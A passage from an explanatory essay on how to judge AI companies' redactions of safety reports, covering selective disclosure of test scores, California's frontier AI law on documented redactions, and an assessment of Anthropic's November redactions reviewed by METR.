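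A specific reason for withholding information is more convincing than a general one. If a company says it removed the name of a virus, readers can understand the danger and see that the rest of the result is intact. If it removes a whole page as "sensitive", they should ask why it couldn't publish a range, a rounded figure or a description of the method. A company that hides an exact computing budget may be protecting a trade secret, but that explanation is much less persuasive if the company also refuses to say whether safety testing got more or less computing power than last year.

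Readers can also compare what the company publishes with what it withholds. It might publish exact scores on every test where its model looks safe, but call the scores confidential on the two where the model looks dangerous. Publishing those two scores could be a real hazard, but the company should then be willing to let an outside expert see them and comment. It should also be able to say how long the secrecy will last, since a weakness may stop being dangerous once the developer has fixed it, while a recipe for a toxin will still be dangerous in ten years.

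California has made part of this a legal duty. Its frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety documents but lets them make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Protecting trade secrets is as valid a reason under the law as protecting public safety, so the law won't stop a company from hiding commercially awkward details. But it makes undisclosed redactions harder to defend and keeps the original available to investigators.

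By these standards, Anthropic's November redactions are partly justified. The company gave a reason, METR saw the evidence and listed the subjects it couldn't discuss, and some of the details could plausibly help a competitor. But Anthropic cut most of the best evidence on a question of great public importance, and the commercial value of that material gave it a strong reason to cut too much. A second independent reader, chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR, could check whether a less detailed version of the evidence would be safe to publish.
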